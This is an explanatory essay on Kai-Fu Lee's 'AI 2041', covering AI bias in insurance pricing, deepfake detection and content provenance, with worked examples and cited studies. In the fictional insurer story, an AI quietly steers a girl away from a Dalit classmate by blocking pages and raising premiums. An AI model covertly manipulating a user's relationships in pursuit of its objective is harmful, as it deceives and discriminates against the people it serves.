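# Kai-Fu Lee's "AI 2041" on bias, deepfakes and privacy

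## The book and Lee's general view of AI harms

*AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future*, by Kai-Fu Lee and Chen Qiufan, is a collection of ten short stories about artificial intelligence (AI), each followed by an essay on the technology. It came out in September 2021, and the stories are set around twenty years later. Chen, a Chinese science fiction writer, wrote the stories, and Lee, a computer scientist and investor, wrote the essays. Three of the ten pairs concern harms already in the news in 2021: discrimination by software, forged video, and the mass collection of personal data. Lee's answers to all three come from his general belief that more technology is often the best cure for the harms technology causes.

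Lee earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 with Sphinx, a system that could recognise continuous speech from any speaker. He then worked at Apple and Microsoft, ran Google's Chinese business from 2005 to 2009, and founded Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm. In 2023 he founded 01.AI, a start-up that built large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the book's introduction, he cites his career and the $3 billion of technology investments he has managed as reasons for confidence in his forecasts.

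It also gives him a stake in the answer. Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, reported from an event at the Computer History Museum that 80% of the AI companies in Sinovation's portfolio market their products mainly as a way to replace people. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that 01.AI has since stopped building its own models. It now adapts other developers' downloadable models and sells them to businesses with data software. Such customers would have to pay for many of the safeguards that Lee recommends.

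### The forecasting rule

Lee began with what he calls a "technology map", estimating when each technology would mature, how long its data would take to gather, and how easily a company could build a product on it in a given industry. He also noted regulations and conflicts that might slow the technology down or make for a good plot. Chen then invented the characters, settings and events, and Lee wrote his analysis of the resulting stories. The stories therefore reflect Lee's forecasts only in their technology, not in what happens to the characters.

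Lee restricted the map to technologies that already existed or that he could reasonably expect to mature within twenty years, and he put their likelihood at more than 80%. He mostly avoided anything that would need a fundamental breakthrough, and he acknowledged that he might have overestimated or underestimated some technologies. When the political scientist Ian Bremmer asked him about the 80% figure in GZERO Media's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, a podcast interview about the book, Lee did not soften it and replied that in twenty years AI would disrupt every industry.

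The 80% figure applies to individual technologies, not to whether a company will install a safeguard or how well a society will cope. Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, a review in the magazine *The World of Chinese*, put the number of innovations it covers at over 70. If 70 innovations each have an 80% chance of arriving by 2041, about 56 should arrive and 14 should not. A story that needs five of them at once has a chance of 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, if the five succeed or fail independently. Many of them depend on the same progress in machine learning, so the real chance is higher, though still below the chance for any single one.

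### Deep learning, and what the objective leaves out

Most of the AI in the three stories is deep learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For example, a company might want to predict how many minutes a person will watch a video. The network receives the person's viewing history and some facts about the video, and produces a guess. The training software compares the guess with how long the person actually watched, then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a great many such steps the guesses are good, and the company can show each person the video with the highest predicted minutes.

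A system's objective function is the quantity it is trained to maximize or minimize. For the feed as a whole, that quantity is minutes watched. Lee lists a concrete objective function among the things deep learning needs to work well, along with massive amounts of relevant data and a narrow domain, in a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes*. A neural network of the kind Lee was describing could not fall back on experience and common sense, as people can, when a situation is new or the goal is vague. In *AI 2041*, a spoken summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Lee said that AI learns one problem at a time.

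The harms come from the objective, because whatever it leaves out has no influence on the training. M is the number of minutes that the network predicts for a video, and H is the harm that the video does to the viewer. If one video has M = 7 and H = 4, and another has M = 6 and H = 0, a feed that maximises M will show the first, and would do so even if its H were 400. To show the second, the company would have to maximise something like M − λH, where λ (lambda) is the number of minutes it will give up to avoid one unit of harm. With λ = 0.5, the first video scores 5 and the second scores 6, so the feed shows the second. But someone has to measure H, and the company loses a minute of viewing that it could have sold to advertisers.

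In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal, such as factory smoke. In AI, it is a harm to people or values that the objective function leaves out. Lee told Bremmer that people may watch a video because they want it, because it is gross, or because it appeals to some dark part of them, and that a feed that counts minutes watched treats all these reasons alike. He calls the gap between what users want and what the company's AI maximises a "misalignment of interest".

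The concept does not fit every harm in the book. Somebody who forges a video of a politician gets the result they wanted, so the harm does not come from an incomplete objective function, and a better one would not help.

### The circuit breaker

Lee (2021), in *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, an excerpt from the book in *TIME*, wrote that technology is often the best solution to the problems it causes. His examples are the circuit breaker, which engineers invented because electricity could kill people, and the antivirus software that followed computer viruses. In the spoken summary, he argued that society should invest in "privacy computing" (techniques that let AI learn from personal data without the AI's owner seeing them) rather than stop companies from using the data, just as outlawing electricity was not the best answer to electrocution.

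Lee gives technology different weight in different places. In *TIME* he says that regulation is necessary and that new technology and private-sector mechanisms are "equally important". In the spoken summary he says that inventing new technology is the most effective way to deal with such problems, though regulation is "undoubtedly needed". The private-sector mechanisms include subscription services that earn money by benefiting the user and watchdogs that publish how companies perform. He would also have governments audit some companies' AI.

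Lee told Bremmer that countries should treat autonomous weapons like chemical or biological weapons and find a way to ban or regulate them. According to Parsons, Lee thought it was probably too late for a complete ban and suggested legislation together with built-in hardware that would detect misuse.

The analogy is strong on one point, since societies kept electricity and made it far safer, in large part through devices. But people who install circuit breakers or antivirus software protect their own homes or files, whereas an insurer that installs a fairness tool protects its applicants, and a website that installs a privacy tool protects its users. The insurer may lose money if the unfair model was better at predicting claims, and the website has higher computing costs or less accurate advertising. As with the lost minute of viewing, the company loses by raising λ and somebody else benefits.

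Law also played a larger part in the history of electricity than Lee suggests. Engineers invented the circuit breaker, but building codes commonly require landlords to install it even if they would rather save the money.

Lee recognizes this incentive. In the *TIME* excerpt, he writes that many people think large internet companies are unlikely to regulate themselves, because less accurate targeting would mean less profit. In GZERO Media's interview, he makes the point in his own voice. The companies "can't help but keep doing what they're doing", he says, because they turn users' minutes into dollars and have shareholders who look at quarterly results. He says something needs to "rock them out of the current state". If he is right, inventing a safeguard is not enough when a company profits from the harm. The company will adopt it only if a law requires it or customers will pay for something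 better.

The circuit breaker is a fair analogy for cases where the interests do align. Two hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' records can still train a shared model by federated learning. Each keeps its own data and sends back only updates to the model, and both benefit. A bank that loses money to forged voices has a good reason to buy a detector.

The comparison with a circuit breaker is weaker where nobody agrees on what to measure, because a breaker trips at a current that any electrician can check. Bremmer asked how anyone could build a metric for disinformation when one person's disinformation is another's opinion, and Lee suggested starting with the cases that almost everyone would recognise as false. Forgers also adapt, unlike electrical faults, so antivirus software is a closer parallel for deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or images that show a real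 person doing or saying something they didn't). Lee made the antivirus comparison himself in ITU's *2041 envisioned*, an interview with the United Nations' telecommunications agency, and conceded that some fakes would get through.

### Critics, and Lee's later statements

In *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, Wolfe (2022), who had generally been sceptical of attempts to pair science fiction with factual essays, found this one enjoyable and enlightening. Robbins thought that the book largely succeeds as a primer but was less convinced by its optimism, finding that Lee's solutions start out specific and grounded and then "veer to the fanciful", as when he imagines a complete overhaul of finance. Robbins, who was writing from Shenzhen, also found no discussion of corrupt and self-serving rulers who use AI to entrench themselves. That is a serious gap for the circuit-breaker argument in particular,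 because a ruler who wants total surveillance will not install a device that interrupts it.

Hernandez, in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, was harsher and accused the book of "AI boosterism". He objected that the authors dismiss a new caste system under an AI economy as a worst case for countries that fall behind. In one of the imagined futures, an algorithm awards people a currency for showing compassion, and when the scheme becomes corrupt, the authors trust human virtue to fix it. Hernandez wrote that other authors could have made the same material dystopian. His evidence comes mostly from the imagined societies and hardly at all from Lee's proposals on bias, deepfakes or privacy, so it is better evidence about the book's tone than about whether those proposals would work. Reviewers also disagreed about the tone. Penguin Australia's listing, *AI 2041* (2024), quotes the journal *Science*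 describing the book as an invitation to consider potential harms and the *Financial Times* describing it as a manifesto for seeking out the best in AI, though publishers choose such quotes to sell copies.

The hopefulness was deliberate. Lee thought that the public had learned about AI from science fiction, alarming news stories and prominent people without technical training, and had ended up with too dark a picture. Parsons reports that Lee also believes too much negativity could set off a downward spiral and become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chen decided from the beginning to work against the stereotype of the dystopian AI story, and holds that people must learn to imagine a future before they can create it. These are respectable reasons for writing hopeful stories, but they aren't evidence that things will turn out well. They also fit a little awkwardly with the book's rule of selecting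 technologies by probability, because Lee and Chen chose the hopeful mood for the good they thought it would do.

Lee wrote a new foreword for the 2024 paperback in the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It mainly updates his technical account by distinguishing "AI 1.0" from "AI 2.0". AI 1.0 models each worked in a single domain and needed expensive hand-labelled data. In AI 2.0, one large model learns from enormous quantities of text and other material and can do many different tasks. A narrow domain therefore no longer belongs on his list of what deep learning needs. An objective function still does, because developers still train a language model to score well on something, and the training still doesn't account for whatever the score omits.

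His list of dangers grew to include disinformation that adjusts itself to each reader, and he wrote that regulation will always lag behind innovation. He dismissed calls for a moratorium on training powerful systems as unenforceable, but granted that they had put AI safety on the agenda. He also asked readers to keep the risks in proportion. He sounds more trusting of self-regulation than he did in 2021, writing that industry was taking measures to correct itself and citing a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In the same foreword, he announced that he was starting an AI company.

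By December 2026 Lee had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress. In an interview reported in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%* (Ganglani, 2026), he called his 2019 forecast, that AI could displace about 40% of jobs within 15 years, "very conservative". Language models and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps) had advanced faster than he predicted. He had also changed his view of which work was at risk. His 2021 summary listed creativity, strategic thinking and analysis among the things AI cannot do, but in 2026 he named analysis, brainstorming and strategy among the work most at risk. His rule of leaving breakthroughs out of his forecasts probably contributed to the miss, because such forecasts will be too low whenever a breakthrough arrives. In an extract in Barnes & Noble's *AI 2041*, he doubted that AI would match human intelligence in every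 way by 2041, because this would take a dozen breakthroughs and the field had made one in sixty years.

In 2026 Lee proposed remedies for jobs and management rather than technical devices. He wanted governments to tax the wealth that AI creates and pass it to displaced workers. He also said that AI has a "fatal flaw": it cannot take accountability, so a human must answer for every consequential task a company hands to it. Nothing in these proposals contradicts the circuit-breaker argument. His view of what drives companies had hardly changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Chinese companies are born to make money*, quotes him telling Americans that China's AI developers are not chiefly trying to win a race and "just want to serve their investors". He meant this as reassurance, but in 2021 he had blamed the same motive for the internet companies' behaviour.

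## An insurer's AI that reproduces caste discrimination

The book's opening story, *The Golden Elephant* (Chen, 2021), is about an AI that discriminates although nobody built it to. It follows Nayana, a tenth-grader in Mumbai whose mother has bought the family a half-price policy from Ganesh Insurance. In return, the family shares its data, which in this future India includes fingerprints, genetic histories, credit scores and tax records, all linked to a national identity number. The insurer keeps adjusting the premium to the family's behaviour. It also runs apps, marked with a golden elephant logo, that offer shopping deals, health reminders and life advice. Sharing more data lowers the premium further, and Nayana's mother uses this to argue that her daughter should share her social media account.

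The bargain works for most of the family. Nayana's father gives up smoking, replaces his arrack with one glass of red wine a night and stops weaving through traffic. The apps remind her grandparents to take their medicine and see the doctor. Her eight-year-old brother, whose doctor has told him to cut down on fat and sugar, loses his sweets because the rest of the family now thinks of them in terms of money. The insurer also gains, because healthier customers are more profitable.

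Nayana falls for Sahej, a new classmate whose surname the school keeps hidden. Other girls guess that he is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the caste system whom higher castes once called untouchable. Whenever Nayana opens his page or looks for a present for him, the elephant interrupts with an odd recommendation or a page fails to load. Her mother complains that the premium is rising sharply, although the only figure Chen gives is a rise of 0.73 rupees while Nayana waits for Sahej to answer a call. They meet anyway and walk towards the old slum of Dharavi, near his home, as her device buzzes with warnings.

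Sahej explains that the AI can reproduce caste discrimination without any concept of caste, because it has its users' histories and "our data is a shadow". Its objective function is to get the premium as low as possible, and doesn't include Nayana's happiness. Lee makes the same point in his introductory note to the story, calling such side effects externalities.

The story leaves unresolved how much the insurer knows about Sahej's caste. His mother is ill, and the family can afford its cover only because Ganesh has a special premium for "vulnerable groups", which in the story is a euphemism for Dalits. The insurer therefore has a record that nearly identifies his caste. A real company that offered such a discount would have trouble claiming it didn't know.

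The discount also shows that the plot is only partly about charging people more because of their group. Sahej's family pays less, and Nayana, who is not a Dalit, sees her premium rise. The larger harm is steering, in which the software keeps people from different groups apart. In a Yahoo Finance interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *Sensei Kai-Fu Lee on AI in 2041* (2021), Lee said the app does a good job on insurance and health but "unintentionally" interferes with the girl's love life, because it treats the boy as a drag on her social status and health.

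### How a model learns what nobody told it

A proxy variable is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a forbidden one. A person's neighbourhood, surname, diet or list of friends can stand in for caste.

Lee described this process well on The Jordan Harbinger Show, an interview podcast, though he was discussing credit scoring and recommending the practice. He imagined a lender with access to everything on an applicant's phone, and said the address, the choice of apps and even the battery level would turn out to be relevant. He put the battery's correlation with good credit at "probably" 51%, slightly better than useless, but would keep it because the AI can work out how much weight to give each item.

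Many weak signals can together reveal a person's group. Suppose two groups are equally common and a lender has 1,001 independent signals, each of which points to a person's true group 51% of the time. A majority vote among the signals will be right about 74% of the time. Real signals overlap, so a lender would need more of them, but some, such as an address, are much stronger than 51%. Deleting the caste column therefore achieves little, and a lender who follows Lee's advice to keep whatever is predictive will tend to keep the proxies as well.

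A small example shows what this does to prices. An insurer has two groups of customers, A and B, of equal size. Expected claims are 100 a year for a member of A and 150 for a member of B. The customers live in two equally large neighbourhoods: 80% of the people in Northside belong to B, and 20% of the people in Southside do. The insurer knows addresses but not groups, so it charges each neighbourhood its average claims:

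Northside: 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100 = 140

Southside: 0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 100 = 110

The model does not use group membership, yet members of B pay 134 on average and members of A pay 116. Leaving group out has narrowed the gap from 50 to 18, but a member of A who lives in Northside now pays 140 for expected claims of 100.

Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, proposed a way to remove the rest. Write μ(x, d) for the expected claims of a person with address x and group d. The blind model charges

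Σ μ(x, d) × P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the groups and P(d | x) is the share of group d at that address. Their price is

Σ μ(x, d) × P(d),

where P(d) is the group's share of the whole population. The address can no longer serve as a clue to the group. In the example, both neighbourhoods pay 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 150 = 125.

The formula keeps any effect that the address itself has on claims. If Northside has bad water that adds 20 to everybody's claims there, the blind model charges 160 and 110, while the corrected prices are 145 and 125, which still differ by the 20 for the water. Whether prices should reflect that 20 is a political question, since a neighbourhood may have bad water because of who lives there.

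Calculating μ(x, d) also requires knowing which customers belong to which group, at least for a sample. An Indian insurer that wanted to price this way would have to ask families like Sahej's for their caste, which his school conceals.

### Should prices follow risk?

Many actuaries would object that 125 is the unfair price, because customers should pay for their own risk and every member of A would be paying 25 too much. Competition strengthens the objection. A rival that still prices by address can offer Southside 115 and take those customers away. The first insurer is left with Northside, where it collects 125 and pays out 140. A single company therefore can't keep the fairer price for long, but a law that binds every insurer can sustain it. Since December 2012, for example, insurers in the European Union have been barred from charging men and women different premiums for the same cover,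 even where their claims differ.

The actuaries' argument doesn't justify the insurer's steering. Suppose Nayana belongs to A, lives in Southside and starts spending her evenings in Northside. Most people with that pattern of movement in the model's data belong to B, so its prediction for her goes up, although her expected claims are still 100 (leaving the water aside). The higher figure may be an accurate forecast for everybody who moves the way she does, but it is worthless as advice because staying away from Sahej would save nothing in medical bills.

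Equal prices might also stop the steering, depending on the AI's objective. If it minimises the premium, as Sahej says, keeping her at home would make no difference when the price is 125 everywhere. If it minimises predicted claims, keeping her at home would still serve that objective, and only changing the objective or banning such nudges would help.

### The evidence from real systems

The best-documented case predates the book. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software didn't use race. It predicted each patient's future cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. At the same risk score, Black patients had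 26.3% more chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked automatically for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This supports Chen's mechanism, but the fault lay more in the objective than in the inputs, and it made the disadvantaged group look cheap to treat. An insurer that trained on the same bills might well have undercharged Black customers. So an AI like Ganesh's wouldn't necessarily predict high costs for Dalits, particularly if many of them can't afford to see a doctor.

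What happened next is good evidence for Lee. The researchers worked with the software's maker on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the bias by 84%. Engineers fixed a harm that engineers had caused, without a new law. This was possible because the researchers had records of both race and illness, and the maker was willing to cooperate.

Angwin, Larson, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) compared car premiums with claims in four American states for ProPublica and Consumer Reports. Some insurers charged as much as 30% more in mostly minority neighbourhoods than in whiter ones with similar accident costs. The industry disputed the method. If the figures are right, this pricing was worse than any in the worked example, where the blind prices matched the claims.

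Evidence on caste comes mainly from language models. In 2025 Nilesh Christopher reported in *MIT Technology Review* on a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had to fill a blank in each of 105 sentences with one of two castes. It chose the stereotyped answer in 80 of them, or 76%. Khandelwal and colleagues, who compiled the sentences, had earlier found rates of 63 to 79% for GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, so GPT-5 was not obviously less biased than the older models. These tests show that the models associate caste with status. Because the sentences name the castes, however, the tests don't show that an insurer's model would infer caste from somebody's shopping.

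### Lee's remedies

On PBS's *Will a Robot Take Your Job?* in September 2021, Lee listed detecting discriminatory AI among the problems society still had to deal with. His most concrete suggestion for the state is to audit companies' AI. In his interview with GZERO Media, he compared this to audits by the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority. A government doesn't have the resources to examine every company's AI, but it can examine a small percentage, plus any it has reason to suspect, and the other companies will behave better for fear of being next.

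The threat of an audit deters insurers only if the fine is large enough. If a government audits 2% of insurers a year and an unfair model earns its owner $10 million a year, the fine must exceed $500 million before the model loses money on average. Auditing companies that are under suspicion improves the odds of catching unfair models, but only if someone has grounds to suspect them.

Bremmer raised the more basic problem that AI had no equivalent of the known rules a tax auditor uses to check what a company owes. Lee agreed that governments would have to establish what is unacceptable, and gave as examples "knowingly creating a system that is biased" and knowingly letting through too much fake news.

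The word "knowingly" exempts Ganesh Insurance, because Lee describes the app's harm as unintentional. The insurer in his lead example would therefore probably pass his audit. A rule that covered it would have to look at outcomes, and someone would then have to decide whether Northside should pay 140 or 125, which Lee doesn't address.

The watchdogs Lee favours would run standardised tests and publish the scores every month, so that the worst performers' brands lose some value. In the *TIME* excerpt, he suggests that their dashboards could also track how often people complain about "AI bias and unfairness". Standardised tests seem much better, because a customer in Northside who is quoted 140 has no way of knowing that Southside pays 110, and so has no reason to complain. Nayana becomes suspicious only because the insurer's AI is so clumsy.

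Lee's remaining proposals concern the engineers. On The Jordan Harbinger Show he described a large American company whose recruiting AI marked down women because its training data included too many men. He wanted balanced training data, better education for engineers, and tools that check each training run and warn of likely unfairness, much as compilers (the programs that turn code into software) warn of likely bugs. He thought most of the problems would then go away, which may be true for the recruiting tool. But the data in the worked example has no imbalance to detect, because the groups are the same size and the claims are accurate. A tool would have to compare prices by group, which again requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

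Lee also expects AI to explain its decisions, for instance by giving a borrower the top five reasons for a rejection. "You live in Northside" would be a true reason, but it wouldn't show the customer any link to caste.

At an August 2021 event covered by Gordon (2021) in *Employees may need to keep up 'the pretense of working'*, Lee proposed that AI engineers adopt something like the Hippocratic oath. He also wanted firms to measure AI ethics regularly, as they do their environmental and social performance. According to Gordon, he trusted developers to regulate themselves. This seems to conflict with his remark to Bremmer that the internet companies can't help themselves, though perhaps he trusts engineers more than their employers.

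The idea of an oath still has supporters. Sharma (2025) argues that individual engineers should take on the duty to do no harm before they build anything, because the market pushes AI companies to cut corners and neither consumers nor regulators can see inside the products. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* points out that engineers, unlike medical students, still graduate without one. An oath might stop an engineer from building something she knows is cruel. But Ganesh's engineers, who got a man to stop smoking, could have sworn in good conscience that they were doing no harm.

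### Colorado and the European Union

Two jurisdictions now have something like the rule that Bremmer found missing. Colorado passed its law in July 2021, shortly before he interviewed Lee. It covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as shopping habits or social media, and of algorithms that run on that data. An insurer can break the law without intending to discriminate, if its data correlates with race, religion, sex or another listed trait and people with that trait fare disproportionately badly, beyond what the correlation with losses and costs can reasonably justify.

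That last condition gives the actuaries much of what they want. Northside's price of 140 would probably be legal because it matches Northside's claims. The 30% gap that Angwin and colleagues reported would not be legal if outside data had caused it.

Colorado's detailed governance rules began with life insurers in 2023 and were extended to private car and health insurers in October 2025. In 2023 the state also proposed a test for life insurance, under which companies would estimate each applicant's race from name and address and investigate gaps of 5% or more. This would let the regulator look for proxies for race without data on applicants' actual race, though some of the estimates would be wrong.

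The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but the category doesn't include car and home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and in some circumstances may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to do so. Insurers must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027. The Act sets no numerical limit on price gaps, so it leaves the choice between 140 and 125 to other laws.

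Neither law applies in Mumbai, and Colorado's doesn't mention caste. Both are also better suited to regulating prices than the steering of people's behaviour. Colorado's covers marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims handling, and a lifestyle app that interrupts a girl whenever she looks at a boy's page may not count as any of these. The EU's ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025, is more promising. It forbids using AI to score people on their social behaviour where the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context. Raising a family's health premium because the daughter phoned a classmate looks very much like that. If Ganesh left the premium alone and only stopped the boy's page from loading, a European regulator would have to rely on the Act's separate ban on manipulation, and show that the interference had caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

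## Deepfakes, fraud and the limits of detection

Chen's *Gods Behind the Masks*, the book's second story, is about deliberate harm. Amaka, a young video producer in Lagos, is good at making deepfakes. A client wants him to forge a video that will discredit a political movement, and threatens to release a fake clip of Amaka kissing another man in a nightclub if he refuses. The clip could put him in prison under Nigerian law. The blackmail and the political forgery both use deepfakes to impersonate a real person.

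In the Lagos of Chen's story, deepfake detectors don't protect everyone equally. Public figures get a stronger detector than ordinary people, and poorer countries require less checking. Amaka would therefore have more trouble clearing his name than a famous victim would.

### The forger and the detective

In a passage of his commentary on Goodreads, Lee explains deepfakes through the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The "forger" turns random numbers into a picture. The "detective" receives a mix of real pictures and forgeries and gives each a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the picture is real. The training software adjusts the detective to score real pictures higher and forgeries lower, then adjusts the forger so that its next pictures will score higher. It repeats these two steps many times.

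Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the GAN in 2014, wrote the contest as a single formula:

min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real picture, z is the random input, G(z) is the forgery made from it, D is the detective's score and E means the average. The sum is largest when real pictures score near 1 and forgeries near 0, so training adjusts D to increase the sum and G to decrease it.

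Suppose a picture turns up with probability p among real pictures and q among forgeries. The detective's best score for it is the D that maximises p log D + q log(1 − D), which is p/(p + q). A picture three times as common among real pictures as among forgeries should score 0.75. If the forger learns to produce every picture exactly as often as it occurs in reality, p always equals q, so the best score is always 0.5 and the detective can do no better than chance.

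At that point more computing power wouldn't help, since the file contains no clue. But the result is a theoretical optimum that assumes networks of unlimited capacity and endless data, and real forgeries usually leave traces. Evidence from outside the file can also expose a forgery. For example, a witness who was with a politician in Abuja can say that a video of the politician in Lagos that evening is false.

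GANs were a common explanation for deepfakes when Lee was writing. Stanford HAI's *Preparing for the Age of Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) also warned policymakers about them. Even then, many face-swap videos came from autoencoders, networks that compress a face and rebuild it. Most of today's image and video generators are diffusion models. To train one, software adds random noise to real pictures and teaches a network to remove it a little at a time. The trained network starts from pure noise and gradually turns it into a new picture or clip, usually following a written description. Many voice generators work more like a language model. They break speech into short sound codes and predict the next ones, continuing from a sample of the target's voice that may last only a few seconds. Neither method needs the second network that a GAN uses to spot fakes, though developers sometimes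 add one to sharpen the results.

### Computing power or fresh examples

Lee told the ITU that human eyes could "barely tell the difference" between real and fake. He said that whether computers could do so would depend on computing power, in an arms race between "bad guys and good guys". Diel and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 56 studies supports his claim about human eyes. People in those studies were right about 56% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

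Tests of detection software support the idea of an arms race, but computing power doesn't seem to decide it. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They scored detectors partly by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5. The best freely available video detector they tested scored 0.63 on this collection, down from 0.96 on older, academic collections.

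The best commercial detectors did better, with 78% accuracy on video, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because some of the labels used to score the detectors were themselves based on commercial detectors' results. When labellers couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed.

Much of the failure came from detectors not having been trained on similar fakes. Two of the free video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that looked like the work of diffusion models. After the researchers retrained them on part of the new collection, the gap shrank to about 5%. One retrained detector reached 75% accuracy on video, close to the best commercial product, and Chandra and colleagues suspected that the companies' advantage came mainly from their choice of training data. *Revisiting Simple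 Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised a simple free method's accuracy on the collection's images from 63%, barely above the 61% from calling every image fake, to 81%.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, compared older and newer versions of a detector on fakes from generators that weren't in the older version's training data. The newer versions raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. Both researchers work for BitMind, which sells the detector and promotes constant retraining as its advantage, but their result agrees with the independent tests. It also suggests that defenders will remain at a disadvantage, because they can't train on a new generator's fakes until the generator exists.

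The same tests are also relevant to Chen's point about unequal protection. About 79% of the 2024 collection is in English, and even retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate in other languages, so a forged speech in Yoruba or Igbo might well be harder to detect than one in English.

Human experts may still be better than software at detecting deepfakes. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts are at least 90% accurate, because their labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items they checked twice. But two labellers can make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy. The analysts could also look for a clip's original and read what fact-checkers had written about it. This helps, but a website doesn't have time to do it for every upload.

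### Scanning every upload

In the ITU interview, Lee's main remedy is to build his antivirus-style scanners into all websites, and he says people will need to get used to the fakes that the scanners miss. The number of real videos that the scanners would flag as fake is a greater problem.

Suppose people upload a million videos to a website, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real videos. It flags 990 fakes and 9,990 real videos, so only 9% of the 10,980 flagged videos are fake. For half of the flagged videos to be fake, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one real video in a thousand.

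Existing detectors do worse. The best commercial image detector in the 2024 tests caught 71% of fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. That sounds excellent, but most images in the test were fake to begin with, and the figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 1% of the real ones. BitMind's video detector, when Miyachi and Uys set it to flag 1% of real videos, caught only 24% of the fakes in the same collection. Those fakes dated from 2024 and the detector from April 2026, so it had the advantage of two years' hindsight. On a million uploads with 1,000 fakes, the results would be:

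| Detector | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Share of flagged items that are fake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imagined detector, 99% caught | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Best commercial image detector, tested by Chandra and colleagues | 710 | about 10,000 | about 7% |
| BitMind's video detector, tested by Miyachi and Uys | 240 | 9,990 | 2% |

A website that deleted everything its scanner flagged would remove far more real videos than fake ones. If it only attached warnings, the false ones would help anyone who wanted to dismiss a genuine recording. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim the video is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend."

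The same detector is much more useful where fakes are common. If one in ten of the identity videos a bank receives is fake, the imagined detector would flag 99,000 fakes and 9,000 real videos out of a million videos, and 92% of its warnings would be right. Journalists checking a clip that already looks suspicious are in a similar position. Lee's scanner therefore makes more sense as a tool for checking suspicious videos than for screening every video.

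The arithmetic also affects the scores for fake content that Lee wants watchdogs to publish. A website with no deepfakes would still have 1% of its videos flagged, ten times the true share of fakes in the example. A watchdog would have to test websites by planting its own fakes.

### Signing pictures at the camera

Lee's other technical remedy is to authenticate real material instead of looking for fakes. He told the ITU that devices could perhaps authenticate content as they capture it, but that upgrading every camera and phone would take 20 years. His commentary in the book describes a system in which every device would record its photos and videos on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries are very hard to alter, and websites would require that proof for any photo. He writes that this "will eliminate deepfakes" in the very long term but won't arrive by 2041, because every device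 would need it and blockchains are too slow. In the meantime, according to a reader's summary in Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, he hopes for steadily better detection tools.

Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* (2019) described start-ups that were already working on authentication at capture, at least one of them using a blockchain.

The industry has since found a way to authenticate photos without a shared ledger. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for attaching signed records to files. A camera computes a short code from the picture, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes the picture, the hash no longer matches, unless the editing software adds a signed record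 of the change. This removes one of Lee's two obstacles, because no ledger has to process billions of photos.

The other obstacle is shrinking faster than he expected. In 2023 Leica sold the first camera with the standard built in. In 2025 Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached the records to pictures edited with its AI tools, and Google's Pixel 10 attached them to every photo taken with its own camera app. Apple's new iPhones that year had no equivalent. But in October 2025 California passed a law requiring new phones and cameras sold there from 2028 to be able to attach such records. If manufacturers don't make separate models for California, and people keep a phone for about five years, most phones in rich countries could sign their pictures by the mid-2030s. Lee's estimate of 20 years would then be too pessimistic for those countries, though probably not for every device in the world.

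Signing a picture is only useful if somebody checks the signature. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA records to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real. Starting in 2027, the Californian law will also require large platforms to show such records. The signing itself can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one of its cameras would sign an image it shouldn't.

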